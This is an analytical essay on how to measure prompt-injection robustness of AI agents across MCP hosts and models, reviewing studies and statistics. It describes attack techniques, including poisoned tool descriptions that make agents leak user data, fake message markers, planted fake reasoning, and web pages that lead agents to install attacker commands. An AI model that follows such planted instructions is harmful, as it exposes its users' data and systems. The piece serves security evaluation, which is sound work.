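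The same doubt applies to the most striking result, the range from 0% to 100% for direct prompt injection. Each platform ran a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Claude Desktop from that of Opus 4.5. The attack was also a request in the user's own prompt to ignore a tool's description and reveal a credential, so the result is weak evidence about instructions planted in outside material. When the researchers did hide instructions in a file, OpenAI's 0% rate came from file path errors, and the model never refused. These problems don't affect the results for intercepted traffic, because those attacks don't involve the model.

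Yang and colleagues also added two published defences, MCIP-Guardian and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks, which work partly by helping the model recognize threats. Neither applied to the five attacks that bypass the model. MCIP-Guardian's effect also varied by host. Against the attack that leaks the tool list, it cut the success rate from 100% to 0% in Claude Desktop but only to 86.7% on the OpenAI host, and it made no difference in Cursor.

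### When the host runs a tool the model did not choose

Uniform success does not show whether one host could do better than another. Li and Gao did find a difference between hosts. They tested Cursor, Windsurf (another code editor), Cline and Claude Desktop with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each pairing five times, although Claude Desktop could run only the Claude model.

Cursor mixed up tools with identical names, which none of the other three hosts did. In the test, two servers each offered a tool for sending email. According to OpenAI's log, the model selected the second server's tool, but the first server sent the confirmation. An attacker whose server came first in the configuration file could have received messages meant for a trusted service. Cursor's developer acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue.

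We would expect this pattern if the host determines whether the attack works. The cause was a piece of host code that ignored the server's name, and the fix is to make the code use it.

Li and Gao's other mismatch begins with a mistake by the model. If a user removes a server and reopens an old conversation, the model may call a removed tool that still appears in the history. All four hosts tried to run the missing tool without checking whether it was still on the list. Windsurf handled the problem best and Cline worst. The calls failed, so the direct harm was small, but the error message could lead the model to pick a wrong tool next. Either the model or the host could prevent this, though the host needs only a simple lookup.

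The success of Li and Gao's poisoned tools, by contrast, varied by model. Across all hosts, malicious descriptions succeeded in 18 of 45 runs with GPT-4o, 51 of 60 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44 of 45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. False error messages, which told the model that a tool needed more information, succeeded in 31 of 45 runs with GPT-4o and nearly always succeeded with the other two. Li and Gao conclude that success depends mainly on the model, since none of the hosts verifies what the model asks for.

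GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion less well. Descriptions written to extract its system prompt, tool list or conversation history worked in none of five runs in Cursor, one of five in Windsurf and all five in Cline. Five runs is a small sample, and Li and Gao present their figures as evidence that the attacks are feasible, not as estimates of how often they succeed. But a difference between none and five is hard to attribute to chance, so the host seems to matter even for attacks that need the model's cooperation.

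### What a host can fix

A host can stop a tool-centric attack for every model at once. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor took three days to fix a flaw that let a software project run commands before the user had trusted it. An earlier flaw, MCPoison, let an attacker alter an MCP configuration after the user had approved it once. Huang and colleagues list fixes for Cursor, including version 1.3, but still consider Cursor's handling of trust risky for unfamiliar code.

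Sandboxing limits what hostile code can do without having to recognize the code as hostile. GitHub (2026) announced in April that the code editor VS Code can run local MCP servers on macOS and Linux in a sandbox that restricts their access to files and the network. If the limits are tight, start-up code that tries to steal a password file will fail whichever model the host uses. The same limits would apply to the code behind tools, resources and templates.

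Zhao and colleagues, Li and Gao, and Yang and colleagues did not test VS Code, and the hosts they did test have not gone as far with sandboxing. Cursor introduced a sandbox in version 2.0. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, commands inside it can't use the network or write outside the project and a temporary folder, though they can read most of the user's files. Version 2.5 lets users choose which network connections the sandbox allows. But Cursor's *Run Modes* describes sandboxing as a layer for shell commands, the commands an agent types into a terminal, and a malicious server's own code doesn't run that way.

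Cursor requires the user to approve each connection to an MCP server and then each tool call, unless the user has allowed the tool in advance. The connection request gives the user a chance to stop hostile start-up code, but someone who has just decided to install a server will probably approve it. An optional classifier can review MCP calls instead, but Cursor warns that the classifier can make mistakes and is not a security boundary.

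Claude Desktop's protection is harder to establish. Huang and colleagues list sandboxing among its defences, based on existing reports. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the security company LayerX found that the extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for easy installation, run with full privileges on the user's machine. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score, and Anthropic decided not to fix it at the time.

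A sandbox may also contain the agent but not its MCP servers. Docker warns that local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine that holds the agent, and Codex has a similar gap. A user who reads that an agent is "sandboxed" needs to know which programs the sandbox contains.

Even a sandbox around the server can't prevent every tool-centric attack. A malicious email server needs access to the user's messages and the network to do its advertised job, and it can use both to copy the messages to an attacker. Sandboxes can also fail. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that leading coding agents were vulnerable when a program outside the sandbox read what the agent had produced inside it.

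### Attacks that mix text and code

Some attacks need the model to follow planted text and the host to run code. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes one that begins when a developer's agent reads an attacker's website. Hidden instructions on the site lead the model to propose adding the attacker's launch command to the host's MCP configuration. Windsurf applied the change and ran the command without asking the developer.

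This attack fails if the model ignores the website or the host refuses to run the new command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but found that the attack required no user action only in Windsurf. In the other hosts, a person could still interrupt it. Resistance to an attack like this therefore depends on both the model and the host, even though the last step is ordinary code.

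OX Security and Anthropic disagree about who should fix the underlying problem. MCP's official software kits start a local server with whatever command the configuration contains. OX Security wants the kits to accept only approved commands, which would protect every host built on them. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the design, leaving developers to check the commands.

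Anthropic has a point, since starting a program is how a local server works, and no list of permitted commands is a complete defence. One of OX Security's own cases, in a product called Upsonic, got around such a list by passing harmful arguments to permitted commands. But leaving the problem to developers has produced uneven protection. In OX Security's table of ten vulnerable products, only three had patches. (OX Security sells protection against this kind of flaw, so it has an interest in describing the risk as large.)

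### Defences that nobody had built

An attack may succeed on every host because it is impossible to stop or because the hosts' developers have not tried to stop it. Zhao and colleagues' test of security scanners supports the second explanation for attacks that use code. They generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each category, and ran two scanners on them. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect source code and configuration files, detected 45 of the 50 servers with dangerous launch settings or malicious code. It detected only four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten with malicious tool outputs.

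The attacks that no host stopped were often the easiest to detect in advance. But the test contained no harmless servers, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the scanner would raise. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, which a user might accept when installing a server but not every time the host starts.

The other scanner, mcp-scan, detected only four of the 120, and all four were poisoned descriptions. It has to launch a server to examine it, so any hostile start-up code runs before the scan is complete.

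AI-Infra-Guard's results also suggest that a model could help stop some attacks that currently bypass it. A server's start-up code bypasses the model because current hosts launch servers without a model check. A host could have a model inspect the code first and refuse to start a suspicious server. The attack's success would then depend partly on the quality of that model, but the host would still have to run the check and enforce the result.

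## Whether a failed attack shows that a platform is safe

A failed attack doesn't necessarily show that a platform is safe. It may have failed only because nobody has written the version that would work there. A success rate of zero may be due to the platform, in which case similar attacks should fail too, or to the particular attack that the testers tried.

The 15 failures against GPT-4o in Cursor don't show whether that combination is safe. Cursor's system prompt probably explains why this text failed, but an attacker who had read the prompt might write a text that works.

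### How an attack can fit one target and miss another

An attacker who plants text usually relies on assumptions about the agent that will read it, including its message format. Each model family has its own markers for where a user's message or a tool's result begins and ends, and an attacker can imitate them to make planted text look like a new message from the user. Imitating one family's markers may have little effect on a model trained on another's. In the Arena competition, the GPT and Claude families were both more susceptible to fake markers, while open-weight models had other weaknesses.

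An attack may also depend on an assumption about how the model reasons. Some attackers plant fake reasoning, hoping the model will mistake it for its own. Dziemian and colleagues found that this strategy had the highest success rate in the competition, at 4.3% of attempts. When they reran successful attacks on other models, it succeeded 27% of the time, behind three other strategies at about 30%. They suggest that reasoning formats differ between models, but a gap of about three points is weak evidence for this.

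Attackers also have to get practical details right. An attack that names a tool will fail in a host where that tool has a different name. In Yang and colleagues' test of the OpenAI host, file-based injection scored zero because of an error in file paths. Participants in the Arena knew which tool call they had to produce, whereas a real attacker would have to find that out first.

Whether an attack works also depends on the channel that delivers it. Commands written for tool results almost never worked when *MCPTox* put them in tool descriptions. In the Arena, only one strategy was among the three most successful against more than one type of agent (coding agents, computer-use agents and agents with ordinary tools).

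Failures like these are weak evidence of resistance, because a small edit to the attack might be enough to reverse them.

### The Arena's transfer experiment

Transfer is the success of an attack on a target other than the one it was made for. To measure it, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each one once on the 13 models from the competition and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. (Four models that can't process images skipped the computer-use scenarios and faced 2,449.)

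| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat the strongest model worked on all the others, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues think an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a general weakness in how models follow instructions. Simpler tricks are enough to beat a weak model, but stronger models have learned to resist them.

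A model can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to others. As the bottom row shows, a tester who had only the Qwen attacks could have tried 276 of them on Opus 4.5, all of which had worked on Qwen, and recorded a success rate of 0%. But the same competition had produced 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5. The public part of the data would be even more misleading as a test set. The organizers released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model in the experiment, so all of those closed models would get a perfect score.

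Across the whole set, attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 rate amounts to about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks that had already beaten that model. Those 44 made up fewer than 2% of the attacks but about a third of the successes, so Opus 4.5 would have looked considerably safer on a test set without them.

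Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, about the same as for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but well short of 100%. A language model's output varies by chance, so one failure is not much evidence of safety, even when the attack suits its target. If an attack works half the time, a tester will miss it half the time with one try and one time in eight with three. The attacks from Opus 4.5 lost little when moved to other models, since their success rates there, 44% to 81%, were roughly the same as the rerun rates for successful attacks on their own source models.

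Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge several selection effects. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the measured transfer rate. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Far more of the attacks were collected on weaker models, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so averages over the whole set mostly reflect what works on weak models.

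The scenarios may also explain part of the lopsided pattern. The 44 attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would separate the two explanations.

For comparing platforms, the Arena's larger limitation is that it kept the host nearly constant. It didn't test whether an attack that names a particular tool would fail on a host without that tool, so transfer between finished products could be much lower than in the Arena.

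### When the attacker can revise the attack

A static test uses prewritten attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the target and its defences behave. *PIPETTE* distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, while an iterative-adaptive attacker queries the target repeatedly and rewrites the text after each failure. The same person can do both.

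*AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, argues that a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only to those attacks, and a real adversary has no reason to stick to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the same case in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). According to Dziemian and colleagues, the latest adaptive attacks, including those in that paper, easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. The US government has also backed testing with new attacks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave feedback on the Arena's scenarios and scoring, received the full data, and helped to build the later Gray Swan benchmark, whose results Anthropic now reports.

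Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2026 model, had very different results on two tests. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection planted the same message in tool results 949 times, and the model never carried out the attacker's goal. On FrontierBreach, which uses many different attacks, the attack success rate was 31.4%. The hosts and tasks also differed, so using a single fixed message can't account for the whole gap. Reflection cautions that its 0% results mean only that no attack succeeded in those episodes.

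The results for Beam, Reflection's own model, are similar. Adding a short policy to the host's prompt that told the agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs cut the fixed message's success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% on one benchmark and from 3.6% to zero on another. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to run Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at indirect injection rarely succeeded, but in that test and several others, a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Shade ran Beam in different hosts, so the policy may not have been in the prompt.

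Reflection adds that Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so comparisons between Beam and other models need caution. This training could bias the result either way. The attacker may have learned tactics that work better on Claude, which would make Beam look safer than it is. But the Arena's attacks on Claude models transferred unusually well, so the training might also have made the attacker stronger against other models.

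A similar issue affects the coding test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists it among its tests against adaptive attackers, but Gray Swan optimized the Shade attacker on earlier models and then ran it on the new one. The attack success rate of 0.56% per attempt therefore partly measures how well older attacks carry over to the new model. In the computer-use test, by contrast, Gray Swan optimized the attacker directly against the test cases.

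The card's results on the Gray Swan benchmark are based on 1,130 attacks from a competition against other frontier models. The benchmark's makers chose these attacks because they transferred well, so it is a demanding test of old attacks, but it can't include an attack that someone would find only by working on Opus 5. Anthropic warns that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable because that model was in the competition. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 itself.

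Changing the attacker can even change which model looks safer. Claude Mythos 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic also tested both in a browser agent against professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. But in that test, with safeguards off, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact deployment, and each further attempt raises the chance of detection. That is a good reason not to treat the success rates in these tests as forecasts for real attacks. These limits on the attacker are less reassuring for attacks planted on public pages because, as Anthropic notes in the same card, one planted text can reach every agent that processes the page. The attacker gets many attempts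 without returning to any one victim, though with little feedback on what went wrong.

### Zero in 720 trials, then three in five

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check, and it became the default in August 2026. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested it with Claude Opus 5 on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%.

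On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same model in the same mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger describes the samples as small and does not offer the results as a general success rate.

Both results can be correct. The 720 trials cover only 72 scenarios, because the rest are repeats. Even if the firm had drawn those scenarios at random from a larger pool, about 4% of the pool could still work despite a clean result. More importantly, no pool of scenarios written beforehand includes the attacks an expert will devise after studying the defence. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) makes the same point.

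Rehberger's figure has the opposite limitation. It is the success rate of an attack that someone kept because it worked, so it can't show how often attackers in general would succeed. It does show that a working attack exists. A few repeatable successes are enough to refute a claim of immunity, which 720 failures can't prove.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, including a study with 1,053 paid testers, but Anthropic didn't publicly claim that auto mode is immune to attack. Rehberger's result doesn't directly contradict the comparison with manual review, because it doesn't show how many users would have approved the same actions by hand.

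### Thousands of attacks, a few ideas

When every attack in a test fails, trying more attacks makes the result more convincing only if the new ones differ from the old. *PIPETTE* (published in November 2026) suggests that automated attackers often produce near-copies. The study compared two such programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are trained by reinforcement learning. They write attacks, and the training makes them more likely to write ones similar to those that worked.

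PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small model. It succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained two copies of the model, one to resist each collection, and tested both with three attacks that neither had seen. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three new attacks worked.

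| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |

The program that found more attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the top row. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked there on an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

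The study's analysis of the attacks is more persuasive. The researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. They measured how well the techniques found so far explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score should have kept rising if a program kept finding new techniques. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith, it stayed flat or drifted down after the early rounds.

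Both programs were rewarded for varying their output, but the rewards measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer could earn its reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *PIPETTE*'s attacker is rewarded for techniques missing from the list, and it scored about 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours *PIPETTE*, because its attacker trained on the same kind of score and a language model did the grading.

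People also reuse attacks. In the Arena, one participant submitted 63 successful attacks that were minor edits of a single template, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organizers removed exact duplicates but counted near-copies. Successes against some models also came faster after several thousand attempts, probably because someone had found a good template and similar attacks followed. A test that stopped just before that point would have made those models look stronger.

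A vendor whose agent resisted 7,000 attacks may have shown only that the agent resists a few techniques, each tried many times. The number of distinct techniques would be more informative, but there is no settled way to count them.

### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate on one attempt can still mean a high chance of an eventual breach. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

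1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In Anthropic's system card, single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time. For 15 independent attempts, the formula gives:

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38, or 38%

The card reports 20.0%. Other results fall short of the formula in the same way, some by much more.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of a breach if independent | Observed |
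|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios |

(The figures for Opus 5 are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.)

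The likely explanation is that successes cluster in particular scenarios. The last row shows this most clearly. Its rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts amounts to 15 successes, all from one scenario. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any of them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the card gives no breakdown by scenario, but a simple model shows what the two published figures could mean. Suppose that attacks succeed with probability *q* in a share *s* of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. Then:

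*s* × *q* = 0.031

*s* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^15) = 0.20

The solution is *q* ≈ 14% and *s* ≈ 22%. Under this model, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in about 22% of scenarios, compared with 96% if attempts were independent. The Decoder reports three figures for Opus 4.5 that can be used to check the method. When fitted to the rates for one and ten attempts, the model predicts 61% for 100 attempts, close to the observed 63%. Real scenarios surely vary more smoothly, but the fit suggests that the model is roughly right.

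The card defines the result as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts, but doesn't explain how it draws the attempts. If they are different attacks on the same scenario, the successes cluster by scenario, but if they are repeats of the same attack, the successes may cluster in a few strong attacks. The tests of non-Claude models also used public services that may include extra safeguards.

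Chance affects the scenario counts as well. In the coding test, Anthropic repeated its runs with a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. For Mythos 5, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly. A filter shouldn't help an attacker, so the increase is probably due to chance. Some scenarios in which all 200 attempts fail would therefore have at least one success in a second set of 200.

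If attacks succeed only in some scenarios, a tester with 200 trials learns more about a platform from 40 scenarios with five attempts each than from two scenarios with 100 each. A tester who tries only two could easily pick two where the attack never works.

### What would settle the question for one platform

A zero success rate reflects the platform's own safety if the platform would block every attack of that kind, whatever its wording. For example, an agent with no way to send data out cannot leak a secret. Testers can check this without writing a clever attack, by sending the harmful tool call directly to the host as if the model had produced it. If the host blocks the call every time, no wording will get that call through, and the result holds for any model on that host. The result covers only that action, so testers need to repeat the check for every other route to the same harm.

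Where the host would carry out the call, a result of zero successful attacks depends on how the model responds, and it can only be partial evidence of safety. Testers should first establish that the attack could have succeeded. The same attack should work on another configuration at around the same time, the logs should show that the planted text reached the model on this one, and the agent should be able to complete its ordinary task. Reflection notes that one model in its comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had a low attack success rate partly because it completed few tasks of any kind.

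After that, testers have to attack the platform itself, with knowledge of its tool names, message format and defences, and a stated budget for revising their attempts. Attacks borrowed from elsewhere are a useful supplement, especially those that have beaten strong models, but the Arena's results show that resisting weak attacks is little evidence of safety. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time. Isolating variables could also help show which part of a platform is responsible for a failure.

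If the attack still fails, the most informative next step is to remove whatever seems to be stopping it. If the attack works once the testers remove a paragraph of the system prompt, for example, they have found the protection and can aim new attacks at it. If it still fails with each protection removed in turn, the attack itself may be the problem.

For GPT-4o in Cursor, the prompt swap has already completed the first half of this work by identifying a probable cause. The second half would be to give skilled attackers Cursor's prompt and a few hundred attempts in Cursor itself. If they kept failing, that would be much better evidence of protection than the original 15 trials. A single repeatable success would show that the original zero successes reflected a weakness in the attack.

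## How much of the measured difference comes from the test itself

Two platforms can get different scores even if they are equally secure. With only a few trials per platform, luck can produce a sizeable gap. An agent that breaks down before it reads the planted text also looks as safe as one that resists it. The differences between hosts and models need explaining only if they would still appear with better measurement.

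### What five or fifteen trials can show

Chance is the easiest fault to check. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. For no successes in *n* trials, the exact interval runs from 0% up to the rate *U* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.025

With 5 trials, *U* is 52%, and with 15 it is 22%. An attack that failed in all five runs could therefore have a true success rate of 50%.

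In tests by Zhao, Hou and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed the planted web page. But each style of text was run only five times in each host, so the true rate for any one combination could be as high as 52%. Combining the three styles gives 15 runs per host and a limit of 22%. Combining all five hosts gives 75 runs and a limit of 4.8%, but this assumes that the host makes no difference, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. The results are good evidence that the two models resist these texts in general, but much weaker evidence about any single host.

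Fisher's exact test compares two rates. It gives the probability, *p*, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The table gives *p* for some of the differences that researchers have attributed to hosts or models.

| Comparison | Successes | 95% intervals | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description in fast-agent: its own system prompt, then Cursor's | 15 and 1 of 15 | 78–100% and 0.2–32% | below 0.001 |
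| Planted resource, Claude Sonnet 4: Claude Desktop, then fast-agent | 15 and 2 of 15 | 78–100% and 2–40% | below 0.001 |
| Planted web page, GPT-4.1: Codex, then Cursor | 9 and 1 of 15 | 32–84% and 0.2–32% | 0.005 |
| The same, first style of text only | 4 and 0 of 5 | 28–99% and 0–52% | 0.048 |
| Misleading server name, Gemini 2.5 Pro: Cursor, then fast-agent | 15 and 10 of 15 | 78–100% and 38–88% | 0.04 |
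| Planted prompt template in Claude Desktop: Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Opus 4 | 14 and 11 of 15 | 68–100% and 45–92% | 0.33 |

The first two contrasts easily hold up, and so does GPT-4.1's. There is more evidence for the GPT-4.1 contrast than its row alone provides, because the attack also rarely worked on that model in the other three hosts.

Gemini's result is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report 14 comparisons in which the same model faced an attack in two hosts with varying success, and a *p* of 0.04 in one of them could easily be due to chance. The last row gives no reason to think the models differ, although Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to Opus 4's stronger safety tuning.

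The rug pull that Yang and colleagues tested succeeded in 14 of 15 runs on both Claude Desktop and Cursor, and in 11 of 15 on the OpenAI host. This is the same split as in the last row, so the same arithmetic applies. A test with 15 runs per platform can distinguish a success rate of zero from one of about one third, but a test with five can distinguish only nearly opposite results, such as zero successes and four.

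These intervals cover only the chance variation in a model's output, not the tester's choice of text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same 20 tasks with the same malicious demand in different wordings. The attack succeeded in 5 of 20 runs when the demand was a plain note and in 15 of 20 when it assigned the model a new role. Rashidi compared each wording only with a third, more authoritative one and found no significant difference, but the plain note and the role assignment do differ from each other (*p* = 0.004, or about 0.02 after allowing for the six possible pairs of wordings). Since wording alone can change the success rate by 50 percentage points on one model in one host, 15 repeats of one text are weak evidence of how often another would succeed.

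### When a broken agent looks secure

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoned tool description that tells the agent to make one extra tool call after finishing the user's task. The call sends the attacker the user's question, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's answer. The researchers made 555 ordinary requests across five legitimate MCP servers and tested four models in the same agent framework. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

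| Server | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72.1% | 100% |
| Mapbox (maps) | 51.0% | 100% |
| PayPal | 89.6% | 100% |
| YFinance (market data) | 0% | 0% |
| Playwright (web browsing) | 0% | 0% |

The attack succeeded every time on the three servers where GPT-5 could use the tools. On the last two, GPT-5 wrote its tool calls in an invalid format, so it couldn't do the user's task or the attacker's. Hu and colleagues treat its 0% attack success rate there as incompatibility, not resistance. A tester who averaged all five servers would get attack success rates of 60% for GPT-5 and 78% for GPT-4o, and would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 was safer.

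An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless you know how often the same agent completes ordinary tasks. Testers need to measure that rate with no attack present, because an attack can disrupt the task. On GitHub, for example, a poisoned description cut GPT-5's completion rate from 72.1% to 50.6%.

A low completion rate is a reason to check the result, but testers can't use it to correct the attack success rate. GPT-4o completed only 21.3% of the YFinance tasks, but the attack succeeded against it 84.0% of the time on that server. Making one extra call is easier than answering a question about financial data. If an agent completes few tasks, the tester has to read the logs to see whether it could have carried out the attack.

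An agent can also avoid an attack by not using its tools. In Rashidi's study, text planted in the first tool's result never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 20 runs. But in nine of those runs the model called no tools, so it never received the text. In four of the nine, the user's own task involved deleting something, and the model declined or recommended doing it by hand. Only the other 11 runs tested its resistance, which raises the upper limit on the attack's true success rate from 17% to 28%. That limit is still far below the rate for GPT-4o-mini, which followed the text in 12 of the 18 runs in which it apparently received it, so Haiku does seem to be more resistant.

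### What counts as a success

For Hu and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the agent calls the logging tool immediately after its last legitimate call. They measure separately how many of the four items the call passes on correctly. On the PayPal server, GPT-4o made the call in 86.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96.2%, so GPT-4o looks about ten points safer. But GPT-4o's calls were also more accurate, with 89.0% of the items correct, compared with 79.5% for Claude. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all the targeted items that reached the attacker intact:

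GPT-4o: 0.860 × 0.890 ≈ 76.5%

Claude Sonnet 4: 0.962 × 0.795 ≈ 76.5%

The gap disappears by this measure. Both measures are valid, but a company would want the first if it is worried about a forbidden connection and the second if it is worried about lost data.

Counting an attack as working if any trial succeeds can distort the result more. Zhao, Hou and colleagues used this rule to report that nine of their ten tool chains were exploitable, even though most individual trials failed. An attack with a true success rate of 20% has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five trials and an 89% chance in ten. The rule is reasonable for showing that an attack is possible, but it is a poor choice for comparing platforms because whichever platform gets more trials will tend to look worse.

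A stricter definition, which the Arena competition normally used, requires the user to remain unaware of the attack. Hu and colleagues did not measure this. They point out that an agent can complete the user's task and still make an extra call that the user can see.

Hu and colleagues also tried the attack in two finished products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both, the agent did the user's GitHub task and then called the attacker's tool, so the attack also works outside a research framework and on newer models than those in the main experiment. But they tested only one configuration of each product and report no success rates, so we can't tell from the results which product is safer. One success in a single trial would be compatible with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%.

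### Following a marker through four stages

Recording how far each attack gets removes much of this ambiguity. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a random marker in the planted text and logged where it appeared in 950 agent runs, including controls with no attack. The log had four stages: the marker appears in a tool result, an agent writes it to memory, a second agent reads it from memory, and an agent sends it out.

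In the scenario that uses all four stages, the first agent reads a poisoned web page and saves a summary. The second agent reads the summary and emails a report. The table shows the share of runs in which the marker reached each stage without added defences.

| Model | Runs | In a tool result | Written to memory | Read by second agent | Sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
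| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every model received the planted text, so the differences arose after that point. The two Claude models completed all their ordinary tasks in the text-based part of the study, so malfunction doesn't explain their zeros. The marker disappeared when the first agent wrote its summary.

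Claude's zero in the last column doesn't show that the second agent would have refused to send the marker, because the marker never reached that agent. Wang tested this in a small pilot with PDF files, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it. The marker went out in two of three runs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, so it only weakly suggests that Haiku's protection may depend on its place in the chain.

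GPT-5-mini malfunctioned in the same pilot. It did not call the PDF-reading tool in any of its 18 runs, so the marker did not reach even the first stage. Without the log, its result would have looked the same as the Claude models' score of zero, which had an entirely different cause.

The marker, a random string, shows where the text stopped but not why. A model may leave the string out of a summary because it recognizes an attack or because the string is irrelevant. It could also drop the string and keep the instruction, in which case the log would not show that the attack was still under way.

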